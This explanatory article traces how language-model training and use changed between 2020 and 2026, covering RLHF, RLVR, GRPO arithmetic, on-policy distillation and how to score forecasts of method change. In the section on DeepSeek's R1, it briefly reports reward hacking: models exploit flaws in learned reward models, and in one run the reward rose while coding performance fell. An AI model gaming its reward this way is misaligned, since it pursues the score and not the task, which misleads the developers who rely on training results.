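# How fast the training and use of AI models change, and how to forecast it over months

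## How models are trained and used, and what counts as a change

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text likely to follow it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and the coding assistants that many programmers now use run on these models. Developers make a model by training a very large neural network in several stages, and they keep finding new ways to use the finished model. Both training and use have changed since 2020, and people who build these systems often say that both will change again within months. Whether they are right depends largely on what counts as a change.

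A method is a way of training or using a model, and capability is what the model can do. The two often change together, so it is easy to mistake news about one for news about the other.

### The stages of training

In pre-training, the first stage, developers collect an enormous amount of writing and code, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the tokens that came next in the text. The Chinese company DeepSeek pre-trained its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The model is nearly always a transformer, a design from 2017 whose central mechanism, attention, lets the model use earlier tokens when it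 processes each new one.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text. Given a question, it may respond with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this in InstructGPT, a version of its earlier model GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whose first task was to write example answers. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

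The team then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate "reward model" to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. The fine-tuned model then answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

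All of this took far less computation than pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, which together are less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for one day.) But a reward model only estimates people's preferences, and these vary, as the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

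When a program can check a task's answer, such as a sum or code that must pass tests, a developer doesn't need the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and defined it as the RLHF objective with a verification function in place of the reward model.

In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) writes that at the start of 2025 every laboratory used roughly the same sequence of stages: pre-training (from about 2020), then supervised fine-tuning and RLHF (both from about 2022). RLVR was added in 2025, and he calls it the "de facto new major stage" because of how much computation it used. Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF are short stages, but developers can run RLVR for a long time before the reward stops being a useful guide, and they spent computation on it that they had originally meant for pre-training.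 Models stayed about the same size, while reinforcement-learning runs grew much longer.

Sebastian Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, covers the same years but names a main focus for each: RLHF in 2022, cheap fine-tuning of small custom models in 2023, "mid-training" in 2024 and RLVR in 2025. Mid-training means a later part of pre-training that uses selected material, for example synthetic data, text from a particular field or very long documents. In 2024, Raschka had classed these techniques as pre-training, because they share its objective and nobody had yet coined the term "mid-training". So Karpathy counts one new stage in three years and Raschka counts something new every year, though they hardly disagree about what happened.

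### The ways of using a model

The simplest use is a single prompt. The user writes something and the model answers straight away.

Since late 2024, many models have generated long working before they answer, in which they break a problem into parts, try an approach and go back when it fails. In his yearly review, *2025*, Simon Willison (2025) dates this shift to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. The extra working raises inference-time compute, the computation used while a model is answering, and lets the user choose between a quick answer and a better one. DeepSeek-V4 has three settings: no reasoning, high and maximum. DeepSeek trained specialist versions for each, with different penalties on length, and for the maximum setting it also adds a written instruction to be as thorough as possible.

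An agent is a model that uses tools in repeated steps to reach a goal. It needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, files and memory and runs it in a loop. A coding agent might open a file, change it, run the tests, read the error message and try again. Karpathy considers Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programmers, the first convincing demonstration of such an agent, partly because it runs on the user's own computer and works with the files there.

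New uses of models also change how they are trained. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two of its models, describes reinforcement learning on whole tasks at a command line, in software repositories and in search, with up to two hours for a single attempt. Developers would have had no reason to build this kind of training for a model that only answers single prompts.

### Three strengths of the claim

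"The methods will be different within months" can mean any of these:

1. Details of the recipe will change.
2. A new training stage, or a new main way of using models, will arrive.
3. Another architecture will replace the transformer.

Some details of how models are built and trained are nearly certain to change over almost any period of months. Raschka lists a dozen modifications that researchers made to one algorithm, GRPO, which DeepSeek had used to train its reasoning model R1. One modification drops a normalising step that another keeps. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a new form of attention, new connections between layers and, for most of the weights, a new optimiser (the rule that turns prediction errors into adjustments). Forecasting only that such details will change is therefore safe, but of little use for planning.

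New stages are rarer, and it can be hard to say when one has arrived. The awkward case of 2026 is on-policy distillation. Distillation in general means training one model, the student, on guidance from another, the teacher. In the usual form the student imitates text that the teacher wrote, so it gets no help with the situations that its own mistakes lead to. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain the alternative: the student writes the answer, and the teacher supplies guidance at every point along it. In one common version, each token gets the score

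log (teacher's probability for the token ÷ student's probability for it).

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.3, the score is about +0.7 and training makes the token more likely. With 0.1 from the teacher and 0.4 from the student, the score is about −1.4 and training makes the token less likely.

This is arguably a new stage of training. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu, describes it as the last stage, used to recover skills that earlier stages had weakened. DeepSeek reports that this stage "entirely replaced" a reinforcement-learning stage that had mixed several kinds of task. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places it alongside pre-training, mid-training and reinforcement learning as a stage with its own training objective.

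However, on-policy distillation is not a new idea. Song and Zheng trace it to a robotics-style imitation method from 2011. DeepSeek also still uses reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other areas, then uses distillation to merge them into one model. Karpathy's test for a new stage is whether it uses a great deal of computation and produces most of the year's progress. By that test, on-policy distillation looks more like a rearrangement of existing stages. Still, someone who had forecast "a new training stage in 2026" would have a decent argument that they were right.

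Replacing the architecture is the rarest of the three changes. *DeepSeek-V4*, despite its alterations, keeps the transformer, and at the end of 2025 Raschka expected the best models to keep using it for at least a couple more years. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 models combine transformer layers with layers of another type, Mamba, whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. A forecaster therefore has to decide beforehand whether a hybrid counts as a replacement.

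### Capability without method, and method without capability

With InstructGPT, the training method changed but measured capability hardly did. The model had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed only in its later training. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to the original with 175 billion. But the new training did not generally raise scores on public language benchmarks, and it lowered scores on several until the team mixed some pre-training text back in. InstructGPT did improve on tasks where the answer should rest only on a supplied text, with made-up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

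Conversely, benchmark scores can rise sharply when the training method barely changes. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two models trained in almost the same way on almost the same amount of text, one with 284 billion parameters and the other with 1.6 trillion. After pre-training, the smaller model scored 30.1 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, and the larger one scored 55.2. Rising benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that methods have changed, even when the rise is steep.

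But capability can also change methods, in at least three ways. The first is that a good model can write training material for others. DeepSeek fine-tuned a family of smaller models on about 800,000 samples it had prepared with R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports the company's finding that this worked better than its attempts to train small models directly with reinforcement learning.

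A good model can also grade answers. For tasks that no program can check, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model and had the model in training judge answers against written criteria. DeepSeek reports that this gave better results with only a small set of human annotations. The practice is not universal, and *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on a model small enough to run on a personal device, describes training that still includes RLHF.

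People may also start giving a model work they used to do themselves once it becomes good enough. Willison (2026) wrote that Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and its OpenAI rival had got "incrementally better" and in doing so had crossed an "invisible capability line" that made many harder coding problems feasible. In *November Inflection*, the software author Martin Fowler (2026) recalls that he wrote his last lines of code by hand around that time, after almost four decades of programming. He still produces software, but AI writes the code. The impressions of two experienced programmers don't measure what programmers in general did, but they show how a modest gain in capability can greatly change how people use models, even without a new kind of training.

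### Five dates

A method does not arrive all at once. There are five points at which someone could reasonably say that it has:

1. *Shown to work*: a public result, open to examination by outsiders, in which the method does what its inventors claim.
2. *First shipped*: a developer releases a model or product that depends on it.
3. *Copied by rivals*: competing developers release their own versions.
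4. *Standard among leading developers*: most of the developers with the strongest models use it as a matter of course.
5. *Common among users*: a large share of the people or firms who could use it do so regularly.

The gaps between these dates can be long. Song and Zheng credit two 2024 papers, MiniLLM and GKD, with bringing on-policy distillation to language models, so 2024 can serve as the first date. When it first shipped is harder to establish, because a developer may use a technique well before describing it, but *GLM-5* puts it no later than February 2026. Rivals had taken it up by October, when the reports on Nemotron 3.5 and Muse Glimmer both included it. Whether it is standard by now is uncertain, since several of the leading companies don't publish their training recipes. Users get a training method along with the model rather than choosing it, so for a training method the fifth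 date is when many people work with models trained that way. For a way of using models, such as agents, it is when people have changed their own habits, which can take far longer.

The dates don't always come in this order. OpenAI was selling access to o1 some months before DeepSeek's R1 paper gave outsiders a detailed account of how to train that kind of model, in January 2025.

Suppose someone forecasts in January that a certain method "will be here by summer". In June one company releases a product built on it, but no rival has followed and few people have tried it. The forecaster calls this a success because the product was released, while a critic calls it a failure because rivals and most users haven't adopted the method. More facts wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the forecaster never specified which event they meant. The forecast therefore can't be scored, and nobody could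 have given it a sensible probability beforehand, since the chance that one company ships something by June may be high while the chance that most users have adopted it is close to zero.

Raschka's own outlook is loose in this way. For 2026 he expected RLVR to spread to new fields and more spending on inference-time compute. For 2027 he wrote only "Continual learning", meaning that models would keep learning new things without being completely retrained. This is a reasonable view of where research is heading, and he did not offer it as a bet. To make it one, he would have to pick one of the five dates, set a deadline, and say which developers count as leading or what share of users counts as common.

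## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, 2024 to 2026

RLVR, in which a program checks the answers, is the strongest evidence that AI methods change within months. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and by the end of 2025 every notable developer had released a reasoning model. Several teams published what they did, so most of the steps can be dated.

### How the training works

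Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) used to be the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models. PPO relies on an estimate of whether an answer did better or worse than expected, so developers train a second network, the value model, to predict the reward at each token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives two reasons for dropping the value model. First, it is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. Second, the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to predict accurately at all the earlier tokens.

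GRPO compares answers with one another instead. With a checkable question, one round goes like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program scores each answer, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software calculates each answer's advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group.
4. The software adjusts the weights, so that tokens from answers with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens from answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

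The formula for the third step is

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be about +2.65, so training reinforces rarer successes more strongly. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

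Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a right answer contains a false start that the model later corrected, training rewards the false start too.

Two limits stop the model from changing too quickly. The first caps how far a token's probability can usefully move in one round. *Tulu 3* used PPO with a cap of 20%, so if a token from a right answer starts the round with a probability of 0.30, raising it above 0.36 does not further improve the training objective. The second limit penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, as measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

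### From one mathematics paper to every leading developer

DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, with results for a 7-billion-parameter model. The team trained the model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, generating 64 answers to each. Its score rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the easier GSM8K. These gains were useful, but they did not suggest that the whole industry was about to change how it trained models. The training was not RLVR, because the rewards came from a learned reward model.

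OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published on 12 September, reported a much larger jump. On AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the working it writes before answering. The company didn't describe the algorithm, and it hid the raw working from users. That day it released o1-preview, an early version that scored 44.6% on the same exam, but not o1 itself.

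In November *Tulu 3* named RLVR and published a recipe for it. The team used PPO on roughly 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with requirements a program can check. A right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one nothing. Adding a reward model's scores made the results worse. The paper presents RLVR as a simpler form of methods that go back to at least 2022.

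In *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), DeepSeek combined GRPO with checkable rewards at scale. The company started from a model that had only been pre-trained and skipped supervised fine-tuning. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, so the 10,400-step run produced about 5.3 million answers. Half of the reward was for being correct and half for putting the working and the answer inside the right markers. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on AIME, up from 15.6% before this training.

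DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this part because a model under long training tends to exploit their flaws, which is called reward hacking. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it did less well at writing and open-ended questions. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned on a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again and then ran a second round of reinforcement learning. It brought back reward models for helpfulness and safety in the second round, but used preference rewards only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps. In an experiment with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

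Other developers followed. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could work with or without long reasoning. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) cites Alibaba's QwQ-32B, from March 2025, as a reinforcement-learning model. In July, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Willison wrote on 31 December 2025 that every notable laboratory had released at least one reasoning model that year.

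| Event | Date | Months since GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* introduces GRPO | February 2024 | 0 |
| OpenAI releases o1-preview | September 2024 | 7 |
| *Tulu 3* names RLVR | November 2024 | 9 |
| DeepSeek releases R1 | January 2025 | 11 |
| Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 12 |
| Alibaba releases QwQ-32B | March 2025 | 13 |
| Every notable laboratory has a reasoning model | by December 2025 | at most 22 |

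The seven months between GRPO and o1 may mean very little, since nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GRPO influenced o1. The later gaps are more informative. Within four months of o1's announcement, a rival had matched it and explained how, and within 16 months the method was standard among the leading developers. Someone who predicted in September 2024 that developers would train models differently within months was right, even if they meant that developers would add a new training stage.

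The dates people give also depend on when they noticed a method. Raschka credits the R1 paper with introducing GRPO, although the algorithm had been public for eleven months by then. Many people seem to have noticed it only when it came with a model that rivalled OpenAI's.

### Who had forecast it

Many researchers had hoped for something like o1. Introducing the interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital calls the combination of language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. (AlphaGo was DeepMind's Go program.) People who worked on computer-checked proofs recognised the approach at once. On the day o1 was announced, van Doorn (2024) started a discussion titled *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* on a forum for users of the proof assistant Lean. Seven minutes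 later, Jason Rute replied that the method was very reminiscent of what already worked in formal theorem proving.

But hoping for a method, or recognising it on release day, is not forecasting it. It is hard to find a public forecast from before September 2024 that gives a date for this change.

Even the inventors of GRPO, who had most of what was needed to train R1-Zero, expected progress to come from elsewhere. The closing discussion of *DeepSeekMath* says that the reward function is usually a neural reward model, and lists ways to improve such models: making them more general, better at indicating their own uncertainty, and able to judge individual steps. It also says that algorithms that tolerate unreliable rewards were expected to bring a "fundamental change". Less than a year later, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a reward model.

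The speed of this change supports the claim that methods change within months. But someone who makes that claim usually has a particular change in mind, and this case suggests that even experts may struggle to predict which change will come seven months ahead.

### How much of the effort moved

The most quoted figure on the shift to reinforcement learning comes from Scale AI, a data company that supplies DeepMind, Meta and Apple. Chetan Rane, who runs Scale's products for agents and reinforcement-learning environments, said in February 2026 that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from "probably less than a quarter" six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

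If that is right, the share at least doubled in half a year. But the figure is one executive's estimate about the product he is responsible for, and he didn't say whether he was counting contracts, revenue or hours. Scale presumably has little to do with pre-training on web text, because developers can collect that text themselves. So the figure probably reflects a shift within post-training, which is narrower than what the headline describes.

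Few published figures compare the computation used in post-training and pre-training. InstructGPT's post-training in 2022 took less than 2% as much computation as its pre-training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that turning the company's base model into R1, including the training of R1-Zero, took 147,000 chip-hours on H800s, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Willison puts the cost of the base model at about $5.5 million, so the additional training cost about 5% as much.

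For one later model, the figure may be above 100%. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, used more computation to post-train its model Composer 1.5 than was used to pre-train the base model. It says no other laboratory has stated this so plainly. The report is second-hand, and 100% is easier to exceed if the base model is small. The three figures cover different kinds of model and use different units, so they indicate a direction but not a growth rate.

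The largest developers reveal less about how they train their models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement at OpenAI came from post-training alone. If true, this would be strong evidence of how much post-training can improve models without new pre-training, but SemiAnalysis is an outside research firm, and OpenAI publishes few such details.

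*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which an estimated 66% or more went to training, research and its own use of Claude. These figures don't separate pre-training from post-training. *backslashN's Shortform* (BackslashN, 2026) relays a statement from Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including reinforcement learning. This is also a total, so it doesn't show how much of the computation was reinforcement learning.

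Even if a developer published how it splits training compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning, the split would depend on the unit. Chips are idle for much of reinforcement learning because the model has to write its answers one token at a time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, assumes in its cost estimates that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training and only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the middle of each range, if both stages used the same number of chip-hours, reinforcement learning would account for half of the cost but only a third of the arithmetic. A forecast that "most training compute will be reinforcement learning by 2027" could therefore be true when measured by cost but false when measured by arithmetic.

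*SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, by 许 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports on a discussion among SemiAnalysis's analysts. They expected the laboratories' data budgets to pass $10 billion in 2026, and said that a single high-quality software task for reinforcement learning could sell for more than $10,000. SemiAnalysis follows this market closely, but these figures are its own estimates.

### What more computation buys

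OpenAI published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME along with o1. They show accuracy rising with the computation used for reinforcement learning and with the computation used to produce each answer. Both charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right multiplies the amount by the same factor. If a tenfold increase in computation raises accuracy by 20 points, the next 20 points require another tenfold increase.

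Scaling up reinforcement learning adds little to the cost of training at first. A developer who raises it from 1% to 10% of the cost of pre-training spends only an extra 9% of that cost. The next tenfold increase adds 90%. Part of the speed of change in 2025 may therefore have come from starting at such a low level, which a developer can do only once.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* responds to Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, who suggests that reinforcement learning is approaching the limits of its scaling, which would leave longer answers as the main route to improvement. Longer answers give a model more time to think without improving each step of its thinking, and they add to the cost of every run. Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks often need more steps, but argues that the price of any fixed level of capability falls fast, so a task that is expensive on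 release may not stay expensive for long. The two claims are compatible, and the dispute is over whether prices fall quickly enough to offset the cost of longer answers.

In the R1-Zero run, extra training helped mainly on harder problems. On the easiest three of MATH's five difficulty levels, the model quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. On the hardest level, it climbed from about 55% to about 90%. Its performance also jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, so part of the apparent gain from training came from letting the model write longer answers.

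More training can also make a model worse. *Tulu 3* reports that a model's average score across all tests was usually lower the further RLVR had moved it from its starting point.

### New abilities, or old ones made reliable

RLVR may produce these gains by teaching a model to do things it couldn't do before, or by getting it to do most of the time what it could already do occasionally. The difference matters for forecasting because the second kind of progress should run out once a model reliably does everything it could sometimes do.

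*DeepSeekMath* tested this by having the model answer each question K times before and after reinforcement learning. Pass@K counts a question as solved if at least one of the K answers is right, and Maj@K counts it only if the most common answer is right. Suppose a model solves a problem in three of ten tries and gives the same wrong answer in the other seven. If training raises the three to six, Maj@10 goes from failure to success and Pass@10 doesn't change.

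Reinforcement learning raised Maj@K on both GSM8K and MATH, but not Pass@K. DeepSeek concluded that training had made right answers more common without improving the model's "fundamental capabilities".

GRPO's arithmetic gives this view some support. If the model gets a question wrong on every attempt, the rewards in the group are all equal and provide no learning signal, so training can only strengthen something the model has already produced at least once.

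That result may not generalize, though, because the model was small and limited to 1,024 tokens per answer. DeepSeek also trained it only on questions from the earlier fine-tuning stage, and suspected this was why Pass@K stayed flat. Later models improved much more. On AIME, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only to 13.4%, while o1 scored 74.4% with a single answer. o1's training therefore did more than help the model settle on GPT-4o's most common answer. This comparison doesn't test Pass@K, however, since GPT-4o may have found some right answers that the vote discarded.

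R1-Zero also came to use words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" five to seven times as often over the run. "Wait" as a sign of reconsidering was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. This could be a new strategy, as the first explanation holds, but it is also compatible with the second, because "almost absent" means the model sometimes did this already and training could have made it more frequent.

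The most extreme form of the second view, that RLVR merely tidies up a model's answers, seems too strong for R1 and o1. But RLVR does need the model to succeed occasionally, which may be why it became so productive only once base models were good enough to do so. Kantrowitz similarly argues that current models are capable enough to attempt agent tasks, which gives reinforcement learning something to improve.

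### How far the gains spread

Within mathematics, training on one kind of task can help with others. DeepSeek's 2024 reinforcement learning used questions related to GSM8K and MATH, but the model also improved on other tests. Its score on CMATH, a Chinese test, rose from 84.6% to 88.8%.

The gains are smaller on tasks less like those used in training. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI reported that accuracy rose from GPT-4o to o1 by 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. One plausible reason is that physics questions depend more on calculation and biology questions more on knowing facts. When OpenAI had people compare responses to open-ended prompts, they strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but didn't prefer it for some language tasks. *Tulu 3* likewise found that training improved each targeted skill but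 didn't guarantee a higher average score.

Rane says that "some amount of generalization happens" but that there are "fundamental limitations". He has a commercial reason to think so, since Scale sells environments and developers have to buy more of them if generalisation is weak. Still, his description of the market fits the test results. Teaching a model to use banking websites takes an environment that covers almost every step a user might take, and Rane sees models becoming less alike as some laboratories focus on coding, others on business software and others on consumers.

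RLVR has spread partly because people have written new checkers. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (March 2025) describes SWE-RL, which used GRPO to train a model to repair software. The reward came from a simple comparison of the model's repair with the one programmers had made. The model solved 41.0% of a human-verified set of real software problems. This kind of training helped make coding agents possible. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) used formal-verification software as the checker, and *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used quality metrics for process models.

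### GRPO in late 2026

Nobody has replaced GRPO outright, but few teams still use it exactly as DeepSeek first published it. The best-known variant is DAPO, from 2025. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO and gives its formula, which discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong. DAPO also weights all tokens equally, whereas the original GRPO gives each answer the same total weight, so a token in a 1,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token answer.

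DAPO also loosens both limits on change by dropping the penalty for drifting from the reference model and letting token probabilities rise further in one round. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a mathematics model to use tools, does the same. The higher cap helps unlikely tokens most, because under a 20% limit a token with a probability of 0.01 can reach only 0.012, however useful it is. DeepSeek had raised the cap further, to 10 rather than 0.2, in R1's first round of reinforcement learning. It warned that a low cap can prevent learning from many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable.

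Another variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. In the example of eight answers, the two right ones would get +0.75 and the six wrong ones −0.25, and questions with rare successes would lose some of their extra weight. GSPO works on whole answers, while GRPO works on individual tokens. Raschka found that adopting several of these changes stopped bad updates from ruining his training runs. That makes the changes useful, but as ways to make existing training more stable rather than as a new kind of training.

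Researchers have argued longest about whether to reward individual steps. In *DeepSeekMath*, scoring each step of the working gave better results than scoring only the final answer. A year later, DeepSeek dropped step scoring for R1 because the benefit was small compared with the extra computation. Raschka expected it to return in 2026, with a second model judging the explanations. The title of a November 2026 paper, *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, suggests that the question is still open, and the paper cites several proposals from that year for giving credit to particular steps or tokens.

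*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, from May 2026, still calls GRPO "a natural default" for RLVR. A January 2025 forecast that "GRPO will be obsolete by the end of 2026" would therefore have failed if DAPO and GSPO count as versions of GRPO, but would have had a fair chance if they count as new algorithms. The training steps around GRPO have changed more than the algorithm itself. For example, DeepSeek used on-policy distillation to merge its specialist models.

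## The forecast that pre-training would end

For several years, developers had improved their models mainly by pre-training bigger ones on more text. In late 2024, while reinforcement learning was starting to produce large gains, reports from the leading laboratories suggested that pre-training had nearly stopped producing them. Many people took the reports to mean that the years of progress through bigger pre-training runs were over.

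### Orion and Sutskever's talk

The most discussed report was about Orion, the model OpenAI was training to succeed GPT-4. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, a November 2024 article in the newsletter Obsolete, quotes the account in The Information, a technology news site. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff he expected Orion to be significantly better than the last flagship model. The finished model was better, but employees who had used it said the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One said it might be no better than earlier models at coding.

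Google and Anthropic apparently had similar trouble. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (Lee, 2024) cites Bloomberg's reports that a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of expectations and that Anthropic's largest model, Claude 3.5 Opus, was running late. SemiAnalysis explained Opus's absence differently, saying that Anthropic had finished training it, found that it performed well, and used it to write synthetic data and score answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet, so moving the large model's abilities into the small one made commercial sense. Lee suspects that both accounts are true. OpenAI had just started selling a $200-a-month subscription, which suggests that customers would have paid for a dramatically better model if either company had had one.

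Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the forecast its best-known wording. He was perhaps the most influential advocate of the idea that larger models trained on more data would keep improving. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. A month later, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, he said that "pretraining as we know it will unquestionably end", arguing that computing power keeps growing while the supply of text does not.

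He set no deadline and did not say that developers would stop pre-training their models. He had changed his mind fairly recently. In a 2023 interview, he had called the data situation "still quite good". Obsolete adds that he had a commercial interest in the new view because his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had much less money than its rivals.

Others soon repeated the claim without the qualifying phrase. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, January 2025), a paper on regulation, cites growing evidence that the "pretraining paradigm" may be "hitting a wall" and warns that governments were writing laws on the assumption that it would continue.

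### Why a fixed supply of text sets a floor

Sutskever's argument rests on scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's loss falls as developers make it larger and train it on more text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The relation is remarkably smooth. As the online chapter *Scaling Laws* explains, developers fit a curve to small, cheap models and then bet a year of computing time on where the curve leads. A common form of the law is

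L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, a and b are constants that developers estimate from the small runs. E is the loss that no model could remove, because text is never wholly predictable. (Several different words could follow "The meeting is on".) The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the amount of text grows. If D can't grow, the third term stays the same size, and no increase in N can bring the loss below E + B/D^b.

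Suppose E is 1.7, A is 400, B is 1,600, and a and b are both 0.3. These invented values keep the arithmetic easy because, with an exponent of 0.3, a tenfold increase in N or D halves the term that contains it.

| Parameters | Training tokens | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.10 |
| 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.95 |
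| No limit | 10 trillion | 0 | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| 1 trillion | 100 trillion | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.90 |

The computation for a training run is roughly proportional to N × D. With 100 times the computation of the first row, a developer could therefore train either the 10-trillion-parameter model on the same text or the 1-trillion-parameter model on ten times as much text. The larger model would reach a loss of 1.95 and the smaller one 1.90. Even an infinitely large model couldn't get below 1.90 on the original text. Once developers run out of new text, larger models still lower the loss, but each tenfold increase in size lowers it half as much as the previous one.

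But the constants apply to one kind of text and one way of training, so a developer can get around the limit by changing either. If the developer selects better text, the model learns more from each token. Synthetic data adds tokens, which helps if they contain something the original text lacks, such as solutions that a program has checked. A developer can also train on the same text several times, although the model usually learns less from the second pass than from the first. Sutskever himself suggested in 2023 that images and other kinds of data would be "a very fruitful direction".

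A better architecture or training method lowers the loss for the same model size and the same text. Magic, a company that wants to build coding agents, says in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it matched the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation, for roughly $0.5 million. This is weak evidence for so large a saving because Magic is advertising its own work, but even a fivefold saving would matter more than most increases in the supply of text.

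### GPT-4.5 and a smaller GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people were disappointed. Josh You of Epoch AI said later that year, in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believed OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

GPT-5 followed in August. Each earlier GPT generation had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pre-training. Instead, it used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI had focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

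This fit the forecast, but a shortage of text may have had little to do with it. Transformer's article gives two other reasons. The first is a shortage of chips. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ operations would have tied up at least 200,000. The company also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. The second is that researchers had found cheaper ways to improve a model, so a very large pre-training run was poor value for the time being.

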